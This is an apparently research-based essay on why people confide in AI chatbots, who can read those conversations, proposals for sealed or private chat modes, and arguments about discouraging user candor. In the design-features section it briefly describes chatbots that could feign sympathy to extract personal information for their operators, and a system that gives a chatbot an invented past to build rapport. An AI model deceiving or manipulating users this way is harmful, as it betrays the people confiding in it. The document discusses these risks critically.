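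Interviews can show whom a machine has replaced as a confidant. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) draws on the experiences of people with mental health disorders who use language models. One participant had "actively withheld information" from a therapist early in treatment but felt able to tell ChatGPT, adding, "I know it wouldn't judge me." Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with a language model than with a therapist or family doctor. These cases come close to extra candor as defined here, because the therapist is the person who would otherwise have helped. But they are recollections from people who had chosen to use the technology, and they don't show how many other patients find a therapist easier to talk to.

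Even devoted users keep some things back. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, programs that play a friend or partner. Several said they were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew, and one said "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Another user talked to the chatbot about relationships and sex, which the user called secrets in the "medium range", but kept the deepest secrets from it. Many felt at ease with the chatbot but were wary of the company behind it. Some overshared without meaning to.

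#### The Dutch experiment on health topics

The older surveys suggest that the most stigmatized subjects should produce the most extra candor. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a difference between topics in a representative Dutch sample of 1,388 adults. Each participant imagined having two conditions, one more sensitive to discuss than the other, and consulting a chatbot about each. The conditions ranged from anemia to eating disorders. Participants then rated how likely they would be to share personal information such as medical data.

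Willingness to disclose did not differ significantly between sensitive and less sensitive topics, or between physical and psychological conditions. People were slightly less inclined to use a chatbot for the sensitive conditions (2.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.83 for the others). Willingness to disclose was low overall, averaging 2.61 on a similar scale.

People's views of chatbots predicted their answers much better. Willingness to disclose was 0.46 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived benefits, and 0.18 lower for each standard deviation increase in perceived risk. Beets and colleagues didn't change anyone's views, so they can't tell whether the views affected willingness to disclose. People who already like using chatbots may rate everything about them more favorably.

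The finding that topic made no difference is compatible with extra candor about sensitive subjects, because the experiment had no human listener for comparison. Suppose people rate their willingness to tell a chatbot at 2.6 for both anemia and an eating disorder, and their willingness to tell a friend at 4 for the anemia but 2 for the eating disorder. They would be franker with the chatbot than with the friend only about the eating disorder. The imagined situations may also have hidden some of the effect, because in the examples Beets and colleagues give, the person has already seen a doctor or psychologist about the condition.

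### What people disclose in practice

Logs of real conversations show that people give assistants sensitive material. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between the public and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. WildChat's creators offered free access to people who agreed to share their chats. The sample included only one conversation from each internet address so that heavy users wouldn't dominate. Software detected personally identifiable information in more than 70% of queries, and almost 15% touched on other sensitive matters such as sexual preferences or drug use.

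The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the software counts the names of organizations as identifying information. It also counts people's names, which are especially common in requests for stories and role-play, where many presumably belong to invented characters. It sometimes misclassified pieces of code as web addresses. But it also missed personal details that didn't include names or numbers. One user asked how much cannabis to put into a glass of infused milk, which reveals drug use but contains nothing the software could flag.

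A lot of this disclosure looks incidental. The software found identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, probably because people paste in whole documents. Someone who pastes in a medical letter for translation isn't confessing, and may not be thinking about its contents at all. Another user wanted help apologizing to a friend for being rude and stealing his things, and could hardly have asked without admitting what had happened. The nurse is in a similar position with her letter, except that she could leave out the drinking.

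*Personally speaking* likewise found that people disclosed personal information, in varying amounts, to a system built for practical tasks. So a system doesn't have to be a companion or act like a therapist for people to start talking about themselves. Neither of these studies included a human listener for comparison, so they don't show whether people would have said less to a human translator or secretary.

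WildChat's users may also be unusual. They had agreed to share their conversations, which should have kept cautious people away, but Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that the arrangement might have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. The models in WildChat date from before 2025, and people may use current assistants differently.

Companion apps produce more intimate material. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, reports a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Of these users, 237 donated their chats. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions, 68.0% included romantic or intimate role-play, and 30.7% included dark or illicit role-play. Role-play is hard to interpret as disclosure,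 because a user who writes as a murderer may reveal little beyond the kind of fiction they like.

People with fewer close relationships reported disclosing more to these chatbots. They may have nobody else to tell, in which case they tell the chatbot things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. But they might tell a sympathetic stranger just as much. The association is also weak, since a social network one standard deviation larger went with only 0.10 standard deviations less disclosure.

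Counting only what people state outright can understate how much they reveal. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one language model play 240 people with profiles from an American health survey, and told it to treat personal details as private. A second model played the chatbot. The researchers then asked another model to infer 21 attributes from the conversations, such as age, occupation and use of medication. It could recover 33% to 41% of each profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. This suggests that someone who carefully withholds a fact may still reveal it through the way she describes her week, but the study doesn't show how much people disclose, since no real person took part.

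### Disclosure over repeated conversations

A computerized interview usually happens once, while people may return to an assistant every day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested repeated use. Its 992 participants talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model with no memory of earlier sessions, one with summaries of those sessions, or one with a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

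Participants in all three groups said that their conversations became deeper and more intimate from day to day. The change was small (d = 0.12 per session), and neither the memory nor the profile affected it. The number of personal details in their messages also rose in every group, but it rose faster with memory, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 without it. By the fifth session, the number had risen by roughly 1.0 with memory and 0.6 without. Over the whole study, the memory group averaged 3.34 details and the group without memory 3.04, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

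If the memory effect is real, people told the model more without noticing, which would be a reason to distrust self-reports of candor, including those behind the null result in *Digital confessions*. But Akbulut and colleagues hadn't planned the test that produced the effect, and they didn't correct it for the many other comparisons they made. People may also have shared more details without sharing more sensitive ones.

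It is also unclear how much of the growth came from familiarity, because the assigned topics changed each day and some topics lead to more personal answers than others. They included ideals for a healthy relationship and a person who drains the participant's energy. The study also had no group that talked to a human for five days, so it can't show whether people open up to a model faster or slower than they would to a new acquaintance.

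As their behavior changed, participants also came to find it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI systems, with average ratings rising about 0.74 points by the end. By then, they were also more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. These results are averages among people who signed up for a week of conversations with an AI and finished it.

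Other long-running studies had similar results. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* followed caregivers who talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot, over several sessions. The caregivers spoke for about 2.8 seconds longer with each session and felt they were disclosing more. Many of the companion-app users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed also described opening up gradually. None of this work included a human listener for comparison, and people generally open up to each other over time too.

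An assistant's replies can also change once someone has confided in it. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with simulated users who followed a script that set how deeply they disclosed at each turn, from public facts through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability. The researchers held the current message at the same depth and varied what came before it, so they could isolate the effect of the conversation's history.

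Models responded differently to equally deep disclosures depending on that history, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The difference often lasted for several turns after the simulated user returned to small talk. For several kinds of behavior, the models differed most consistently from human supporters when a user pulled back from disclosing, rather than when the user opened up. A good listener might notice the retreat and leave the subject alone. Kwok and colleagues studied only the models' side of the conversation, so their results don't show whether real users go on to disclose more. But the results do mean that the nurse's remark about drinking could affect the advice she gets on other subjects later in the same chat.

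### Design features that draw people out

In some experiments, people tend to disclose more to a machine that seems empathetic. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* cites research in which people told more to an empathetic language model than to a factual one. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) tested a robot that gave small signals of attention, and then added active listening. Participants noticed a difference in how well the robot listened, but the main tests found no significant difference in how much they disclosed. A further analysis found slight upward trends in disclosure of information and feelings, but not thoughts. Both trends only just reached significance (p = 0.049 and 0.046), so they could easily be chance.

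People often reciprocate when someone confides in them, and in 2000 Youngme Moon published experiments showing that they do this with computers too. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and a 2020 study by Lee and colleagues, in which a chatbot's self-disclosure increased that of its users. The paper adds that the benefit depends on whether the machine's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the findings as mixed and mentions a chatbot whose deep disclosures failed to create intimacy.

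Kleinert and colleagues also found signs of reciprocity. In the part of their research where everyone believed the partner was human, the language model's answers contained more self-disclosure than real students' answers, scoring 38.0 against 32.3. Participants who read the model's answers scored 34.8 for their own self-disclosure, compared with 33.3 for those who read the students' answers. The result barely reached significance, and the partner's score accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much participants disclosed. It also came from just six sets of AI answers and six sets of human answers, which may have differed in other ways.

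An AI assistant has no personal experiences to confide, so it can usually reciprocate only by making something up. Oh and colleagues deliberately built a system that did this. It asked people about a career worry, then gave the chatbot an invented past with a similar problem. Among the 170 participants they analyzed, the tailored character produced more rapport than a chatbot without one. Their questionnaire didn't measure disclosure, however, so the study doesn't show whether people also told the character more.

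Human-likeness can also reduce candor. *From robots to chatbots* summarizes a study in which users disclosed less to a counseling chatbot when its interface had a visual cue, especially if the chatbot had an introverted personality. That agrees with the older experiments on animated faces. But in the experiment that PsyPost describes, people disclosed more when they believed the chatbot was fully human. Looking human may affect people differently from being human, since an animated face can make people feel observed without offering the understanding they hope for from a person.

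Memory could also affect candor in either direction. It may have increased how many details people shared in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, but Cox describes research in which precise recall of earlier remarks raised privacy concerns. Users of a chatbot without memory between sessions told Cox's team that they didn't feel judged, and one compared the experience to keeping a journal. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* also cites evidence that people may share more when a disclosure seems less permanent. A developer who wants candor could therefore make the assistant remember either more or less, depending on the user.

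The same features can serve someone who only wants the data. Wang and colleagues mention concerns that people could repurpose language-model systems to extract personal information, and Kleinert and colleagues warn that deceptive emotional connections could help to steal it. Such a chatbot would sound sympathetic while asking questions that serve its operator instead of the user. A user who judges it by its tone may not be able to tell it from an assistant that is trying to help, because both ask how she has been sleeping and seem glad that she told them.

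## Who can read the conversations, and the case for changing that

The company that runs an assistant usually keeps a copy of what users type, and other people may be able to read it. The case for changing the service, instead of just warning users, depends on who can read conversations now and what users think happens to those conversations.

The law professor Theodore Christakis compared what five companies told consumers about their chatbots as of 23 February 2026 in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). He relied on policies, help pages and settings screens, and did not audit the companies' practices. He left out Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and all workplace accounts. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) gave the same broad picture of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in September 2026, but companies change these terms often, so some details may be out of date.

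### After the user presses send

Suppose the nurse types the sentence about her drinking into an ordinary consumer account. It reaches the company's servers in a form the company can read, and the company normally saves the conversation so that she can return to it. If a memory feature is on, the assistant may also use what she wrote in later chats. Christakis considers memory the most significant new privacy problem because it turns separate conversations into a long-running profile.

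Software also checks conversations for signs of abuse or danger. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers (models that sort messages into categories) while people chat, and summarizes account activity to look for suspicious patterns. If a conversation is flagged, a human may review it and the company may keep it longer.

All five companies reserve the right to have people read chats, for purposes such as investigating misuse and improving the model. Google is the most direct, telling Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the user's account before review. This protects privacy less when the chat's contents identify someone, as they might if the nurse names her ward and the shifts she missed.

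The companies may use the conversation to train later models. Opting out generally affects only future training, because a company can't easily remove what a model has already learned. On ChatGPT and Grok, rating an answer thumbs up or down can make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out.

A later model is unlikely to repeat the nurse's confession to a stranger. Researchers at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book, but they prompted it with sentences from the book, and a stranger wouldn't know how the nurse's chat began. Christakis found few documented cases of mainstream chatbots repeating identifiable private conversations.

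On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's free plan and Go subscription. Unless users change a setting, past chats and stored memories can influence which ads they see. OpenAI promises to keep ads away from sensitive topics and to give advertisers only aggregate figures. Its own systems could still use a chat to choose an ad, even though no advertiser reads the chat.

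Deleting a chat removes it from the user's screen, but the company may keep a copy for some time. The table lists the main terms Christakis found.

| Service | Trains on chats by default? | How long the company may keep them | Ads in the chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | About 30 days for Temporary Chats; no separate period given for chats that people have reviewed | US test on two plans |
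| Gemini | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Up to 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats, even if the user deletes them | No |
| Claude | Yes | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 2 years for flagged chats and 7 years for their safety scores | No |
| Grok | Yes | About 30 days for private chats, with legal and safety exceptions | No, but Elon Musk announced plans for them in 2025 |
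| DeepSeek | The policy allows it, but the default is unclear | No clear period for reviewed chats | None disclosed |

A workplace account changes who is likely to read the conversations. AI companies typically don't train on business customers' chats, according to research by Jennifer King and colleagues that Christakis cites. But he also cites a NordVPN analysis that lists business account administrators among those who may have access to ChatGPT conversations. A hospital account could therefore give the nurse more protection from the AI company but less from her employer.

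### Courts, police and privilege

Police and litigants can demand chats much as they demand other company records. Christakis (2026, part 2) notes that someone's conversations can become evidence in an ordinary divorce or employment dispute. If the nurse sued the hospital for dismissing her, its lawyers might ask for her chats. An order to preserve records can also override the delete button and temporary-chat settings.

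Lawyers can also obtain the conversations of people who have nothing to do with a lawsuit. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. Within three months the lawyers had demanded another 108 million de-identified conversations. More personal material has also reached the courts. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenage boy who asked ChatGPT to explain a remark by his father, a question that now appears in court filings.

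American law is partly unsettled on how much protection chats have from police. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law on access to electronic messages, protects the contents of a message more strongly than details such as when it was sent. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that prompts and the AI's replies both count as contents. But according to a Blockworks newsletter, federal judge Sidney Stein gave chats less privacy than wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily disclosed" them to the provider. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* undercuts this kind of reasoning, although the decision doesn't mention AI.

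Legal privilege is a stronger protection because it can keep a confidential communication out of evidence. Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, claimed it for documents he had produced with the consumer version of Claude while preparing his defense. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) reports that FBI agents had found 31 of these documents on devices they seized.

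Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim on 10 February 2026 and explained why a week later. According to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), he held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because conversations with Claude were not confidential. He also refused to treat them as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. Heppner had put information from his lawyers into the chats and later shared the results with them, but neither changed the outcome, according to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026).

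Another ruling, *Warner*, conflicts with *Heppner* on work product, so American law remains unsettled on that point. Neither ruling gives people a general right to keep what they told an assistant out of court.

### Shared links that became public

Users can also publish a conversation without meaning to. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini let people share a chat by creating a link to it. Search engines indexed many of these pages, and public web archives kept copies. After a public outcry, the companies began removing the links from search results.

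*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100,342 shared conversations gathered in August 2025. The study's software found privacy risks in 8,131 of them, or about 8%. Details that identified the user accounted for 49% of the risks and locations for 40%, while health information and access credentials such as passwords each made up about 3%. The software matched expert annotators' judgments 77.5% of the time, so these figures are approximate. It also had no separate categories for religion, political views or sexual orientation. People had chosen to share these chats, so those they kept private are probably more sensitive.

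In longer conversations, 60% of the private disclosures came in the last quarter, compared with the 25% expected if people revealed things at an even rate. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may lose track of privacy as a conversation goes on. But some tasks leave personal details until the end, as when someone settles the wording of a letter before adding a name and address.

### What users believe

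Many users overestimate what the privacy controls do. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), surveyed 211 British adults who used a chatbot at least monthly and showed them a mock-up of a setting for opting out of training. Only 54% correctly expected it to stop future training without removing what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would remove that too, and 10% thought it would do nothing.

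Participants were more mistaken about deletion. After seeing a button for deleting all chats, 76% expected the company to permanently erase them at once, and another 12% expected it within days, but OpenAI normally kept deleted chats for 30 days. About 43% also thought the model would lose what it had learned from the chats, immediately or within days.

Participants were less naive about who might read a chat. When Malki and colleagues described company staff reading someone's chat history, 91% thought it could happen, and 93% thought the authorities could use a chat history as evidence in a criminal investigation. But only 40% had already considered that staff might read chats, and only 46% that the authorities might use them. Asking people whether something is possible invites them to say yes, so participants may be less aware of these readers in everyday use than the higher figures suggest.

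Few people, then, seem to firmly believe that their chats are secret. More seem not to have thought about who might read them, or to assume that deleting a chat gets rid of it. The sample came from an online research panel and over 70% had a degree, so the general public may know less.

How mistaken a user is depends on what she believes and which service she uses. If she believes nobody will read her conversation, she is probably right in most cases, because companies describe human review as limited, though users generally can't find out whether a reviewer has seen theirs. If she believes nobody can read it, she is wrong on all five services that Christakis compared, even in their temporary modes, which keep a chat out of her history and out of training but still let the company see it for a while. Someone on a work account may also be wrong about whether her employer, the reader who matters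 most to her, can see her chats. It is close to true that nobody else can read a conversation with a model running on the user's own computer, or one in a mode that Meta launched on WhatsApp in May 2026.

### Making the belief true

Christakis wants companies to offer what he calls Sealed Mode, a clearly labeled part of a chatbot for conversations that would be unusually harmful if exposed. His main example is a section for health and wellbeing. The company would not train on these conversations, show ads in them or use them to choose ads elsewhere. It would delete them quickly and would not pick them at random for human review.

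The assistant could still remember useful facts by keeping, with the user's permission, a health profile covering things like medication and allergies. The profile would stay inside the sealed section, where the user could inspect or delete it at any time. Automated checks would still look for dangers such as an imminent threat of self-harm. In severe cases that met set criteria, a person could read the conversation, and the access would be recorded for auditors. Encryption and special hardware would enforce as many of these limits as possible, so that users didn't have to rely on the company's promises.

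To stop people from using the sealed section for everything, the assistant would refuse or redirect requests on other subjects. This is awkward for the nurse, who came for help with a letter to her manager and mentioned her drinking along the way. She would have to realize she was about to discuss her health and switch to the sealed section before typing the sensitive part. Much of what people reveal to assistants comes up this way, so a section limited to certain topics would often miss it.

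#### How Meta's version works

Meta's Incognito Chat seals the whole conversation, whatever the subject. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, consider it the first real-world deployment of something like Sealed Mode. It works in four steps:

1. The user's phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company runs. The relay knows who the user is but can't read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without learning who sent it.
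2. Before sending any content, the phone asks the server's hardware for cryptographic proof that it is running the version of the software that Meta has publicly logged. If the proof doesn't match, the phone sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that it shares only with a trusted execution environment, a part of the server whose hardware is meant to keep out even Meta's own administrators. The model reads the message and writes its answer there.
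4. The encrypted answer goes back to the phone, and the server wipes the data from its memory.

This protection is slightly weaker than what WhatsApp gives to messages between two people, which only their own devices can decrypt. Here a machine in Meta's data center decrypts the text, so privacy depends on the chips, the software and the relay. Security firms have examined parts of the system. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, including eight severe ones, which Meta fixed before launch. NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing an earlier WhatsApp feature that summarizes messages using the same approach, and noted that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the relay. Researchers have found weaknesses in this type of hardware before, and Christakis and Swire did not test Meta's version.

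Meta contrasts Incognito Chat with the incognito modes of other AI apps, whose operators, it says, "can still see the questions coming in" (quoted in The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*). That fits what Christakis found about temporary chats on the five services he studied.

#### Other ways to limit access

Short retention is simpler, because a company can't leak or hand over a conversation it no longer has. Christakis also recommends that companies let people keep their history without agreeing to training or longer storage. But a court can order a company to stop deleting conversations, and a short limit doesn't stop a reviewer from reading a chat before it expires.

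When people run a model on their own device, no company receives their conversations. Christakis notes that such models are usually smaller and less capable, often lack features like memory and web access, and require hardware and skills that most people don't have. Anything the user saves is still on the device, where a partner or the police may find it. The FBI found Heppner's documents on devices it had seized, so sealing the company's servers would not have kept those copies from the agents.

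Legislators could limit courts' access to these conversations by creating a legal privilege. It could, for example, protect conversations in which people seek medical or legal help, with exceptions for plans to commit a crime. This would be a large step because, in Judge Rakoff's view, attorney-client privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline, and Claude is not one.

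The usual justification for privilege is that people need to speak frankly to get good help. But if people already confide in AI assistants without a privilege, creating one might add little frankness while depriving courts of evidence. A defender of privilege can reply that some people are frank because they don't know their chats lack this protection, and that they may become more guarded as more cases like Heppner's make the news. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise argues that without privacy protections people would be deterred from using AI to learn and seek help. It wants police to need a warrant for chat logs, which would protect users less than privilege because investigators with good grounds could still obtain the logs.

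Privilege also wouldn't stop most other people from reading the chat, such as a reviewer at the company or an administrator at the hospital. Christakis thinks existing law needs targeted changes rather than wholesale replacement, and that privacy requires both legal rules and technical limits.

### What confidentiality would cost

#### Safety checks and crime

If a company can't read conversations, it can't have a person review a worrying one. Christakis and Swire reply that much of the safety system can run inside the sealed environment. The model can refuse a dangerous request or point a suicidal user to help, and classifiers can block an answer, without Meta seeing any of it. They concede that these tools miss some harms, such as requests disguised as role-play or built up over many messages. Ordinary chatbots miss such cases too, but their operators can study the failures afterwards.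 With sealed chats, Meta learns of a failure only if a user reports it.

The hardest case for this position is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June after its systems automatically flagged messages to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not refer the account to the police and was heavily criticized for that decision. With a sealed chatbot, it would have had nothing to refer. Readable chats gave the company a chance to raise the alarm, but that chance was useful only if the company judged correctly when to do so.

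Swire and two co-authors argue elsewhere that police overstate how much encryption hinders them, because they can still use phone locations, cloud backups, facial recognition and much else. Christakis and Swire apply this argument to chatbots, adding that police have no interest in the great majority of users. The argument is stronger for solving crimes than for preventing them. Location records help once police have a suspect, but they don't reveal that someone nobody is watching has begun describing an attack to a chatbot.

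Christakis's original proposal would lose less human oversight than Meta's system, since it lets a person read a conversation in severe cases. But it would also protect privacy less, because if a company can open a flagged chat, a court may be able to order it to open others.

#### Accountability

Sealed chats also make it harder to hold the company responsible for its model's responses. Several lawsuits over deaths and violence depend on what a chatbot company knew or should have known. Christakis and Swire point out that sealing conversations greatly reduces what anyone can later prove the company knew. They suggest judging the company on its design choices instead, such as what its filters block and which requests its model refuses.

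That would work for faults that testers can reproduce. It would help less if a family suspects that an assistant encouraged a relative's suicide, because Incognito Chat deletes the conversation when the user leaves, and the family may have no other record. Companies that monitor their chats closely, by contrast, risk creating evidence against themselves each time they record a flag.

#### Revenue and usefulness

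Confidentiality could be expensive. OpenAI lost close to $8 billion in 2025, and only about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users paid for it, according to figures Christakis cites. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defends advertising as a way to serve people who can't afford a subscription. A sealed section for health would lose OpenAI little ad revenue, because the company already promises to keep ads away from sensitive topics. Sealing every conversation would cost a company that depends on personalized ads much more.

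Companies would also lose training data. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to make up for it with public, licensed and synthetic text, along with conversations that users choose to report. They accept that some improvements would come more slowly. Users lose something too, because Incognito Chat keeps nothing after they leave. A person managing a long illness may prefer an assistant that remembers her medication. Christakis's sealed health profile is meant to meet that need, but Meta's launch version has nothing like it.

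Christakis argues that trust will become a competitive advantage, so privacy could partly pay for itself. Users' behavior gives this argument limited support. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, only 7% had opted out of training, although most didn't know they could. Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages in the same month that it launched Incognito Chat, saying that very few people had turned the encryption on. Some outside analysts suspected that the real reason was pressure from police and child-safety groups.

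#### Harms that privacy doesn't touch

Some harms don't depend on who can read the chat. An assistant can give the nurse bad advice about alcohol withdrawal even in a completely private chat. In *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, Jungco quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who thinks that people's questions to an AI should stay private but warns that they place "a great deal of trust in the AI not to lead users astray". Blocking access to chats on the server also wouldn't help if the nurse left the sentence about drinking in the letter she sent, or if her manager saw it on her screen.

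A defender of confidentiality can accept all this, since a locked filing cabinet doesn't improve a doctor's advice either. A bigger problem is that sealed modes protect only the people who use them. People who assume ordinary chats are private have no reason to look for a sealed one, though the change was meant to correct their mistake. Making sealed chats the default would solve this, but it would also extend the losses in safety, revenue and memory to every conversation. If the sealed mode stays optional, the service still has to tell these people that ordinary chats aren't private.

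## The case for leaving candor alone

An assistant has to respond when someone confides in it, no matter who else can read the conversation. People who would leave candor alone want the assistant to use what the person said and not treat the frankness itself as a problem.

### The human listener as a baseline

Calling this candor "extra" treats what people tell other humans as the right amount, but that may be too little. Defenders of candor think it often is, because shame keeps people from saying what they would like to say. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and to rate an AI chatbot and a human stranger as possible listeners. People expected the stranger to be more supportive (d = 0.43) but also more judgmental (d = 0.71), and about 68% chose the AI. The extra admissions that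 people make to computers are also probably true in most cases.

But people have reasons besides shame for keeping quiet. The nurse hides her drinking from her manager partly because she could lose her licence, which would be a reason even if she felt no shame. A better baseline than what she tells any actual listener is what she would say if she knew who could find out and weren't afraid of losing anyone's respect. Talking to a machine brings her closer to that baseline if it relieves her shame, but takes her further from it if it makes her forget a real risk.

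Fear of judgment can also be exaggerated. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to text for five minutes with another participant who had been told to be supportive. Afterwards, those assigned to a human listener rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. People who talked to an AI also found it less judgmental than expected, but by only 0.52 points. This supports the claim that reticence toward humans is a poor guide to what people want to say. Someone who always chooses the machine may also never learn that people are kinder than she feared. However, the result may not extend to listeners such as managers, who haven't been told to be supportive.

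### What people gain by confiding

An assistant can give better advice when it has all the relevant facts. If it doesn't know someone drinks heavily, it may fail to warn them about combining alcohol with a new sleeping pill. Some of the earliest evidence that a computer could make good use of sensitive answers comes from suicide prevention. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist John Greist and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin built a program that interviewed suicidal patients and estimated whether they would attempt suicide. The 22 patients in their first test preferred the program to talking to a physician.

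The program also seemed better than clinicians at identifying people who would attempt suicide, though it was slightly worse at identifying those who would not. Time's *A computer may know* reported how its predictions compared with therapists' in 72 cases, but the computer's success was based on only three patients. Levine, Ancil and Roberts, in *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, had a computer and then a psychiatrist interview 102 patients who had come to hospital after harming themselves. The computer again predicted suicidality better. The patients' personalities affected how the clinicians perceived their symptoms, so a human listener may misjudge even what a patient does say.

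These studies don't show how much of the advantage came from candor. A program also weighs every patient's answers by the same rules, and a clinician who had the same written answers might have done as well. Either way, the prediction would still depend on frank answers.

Confiding can also make people feel better. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* describes an experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) in which participants talked about either their feelings or their schedule for the day. Their partner was always a person, but the researchers told some of them it was a chatbot. Those who talked about their feelings felt better and more understood than those who described their schedules. Believing their partner was a chatbot changed neither this benefit nor how much they disclosed.

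The experiment had only 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. If half of them thought their partner was a chatbot and half thought it was a person, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about d = 0.4 either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Human partners also wrote every reply, because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough.

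Newer experiments have used real AI replies. In *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026), 279 people vented to what they believed was either an AI or a human, but a language model wrote all the replies. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. Because everyone vented, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from venting. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes research in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect.

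The benefit seems to depend on whether people wanted to talk to an AI. Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they preferred an AI or a human listener, then assigned them one at random. Among those who preferred the AI, people assigned to it rated their listener 0.72 points more empathetic than people assigned to a human rated theirs. Those who preferred a human rated the AI no more empathetic than a human listener. A separate model gave the AI's messages equal empathy scores in both groups, so the difference probably lay in how people received them. This supports leaving candor alone, because the people who gain most are those who chose to confide in a machine.

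Some of the benefit may depend on people not knowing that the listener is a machine. Kleinert and colleagues found that, in personal conversations, their language model created more closeness than human partners did only when participants thought it was human. An assistant that is honest about being a machine doesn't have that advantage.

### The people a discouraging reply might silence

If a user confesses something and the assistant advises her not to share sensitive information, she may leave out important details next time or stop asking for help. Defenders of candor worry most about users who have nobody else to tell. Among Character.AI users, those with fewer close relationships disclosed more, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that people who use AI for emotional support often lack access to human support. Because these users disclose more, they may receive this advice more often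 than others.

Suppose 1,000 people tell an assistant something painful, and 300 of them have no one else to tell. If a discouraging reply makes 5% of those 300 and 5% of the other 700 stop talking, 50 people stop, including 15 who can't take the problem elsewhere. A company that tracked only average satisfaction might not notice those 15, even if some of them were in danger.

Privacy reminders are riskiest in a crisis, because someone who has just typed that she wants to die could easily take one as a rejection. Zhang and colleagues warn that an inadequate response to distress could delay someone from seeking help from a person who could provide it. Their warning also applies to an assistant that welcomes the disclosure and then handles it badly, so an assistant that leaves candor alone still has to respond well to the crisis. It can encourage someone to call a crisis line without suggesting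 that she was wrong to speak.

There is little direct evidence that counteracting candor keeps people from seeking help. In the Dutch survey experiment on health topics, people who saw more risk in chatbots were less willing to disclose, but that was only a correlation. To measure any such effect, researchers would have to randomly vary how an assistant responds to a disclosure and track whether people still got help, from the assistant or anyone else.

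Confiding in an AI might also make it easier to approach a person later. *Judgment-Free but Not Risk-Free* suggests that people use AI companions to rehearse saying difficult things aloud. If so, an AI reply that discourages candor could also prevent a later conversation with a doctor. The evidence is a single survey that asked people to recall their own behavior, and people who readily seek help may simply be more willing to confide in anyone.

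### Informed users and mistaken users

A woman may know that the company stores her chats and that a reviewer might see them, and still tell the assistant about an abortion because she wants advice. Her choice is informed and voluntary, so soft paternalism gives the assistant no reason to dissuade her. Trying to stop her for her own good could be justified only by hard paternalism, which is much more controversial.

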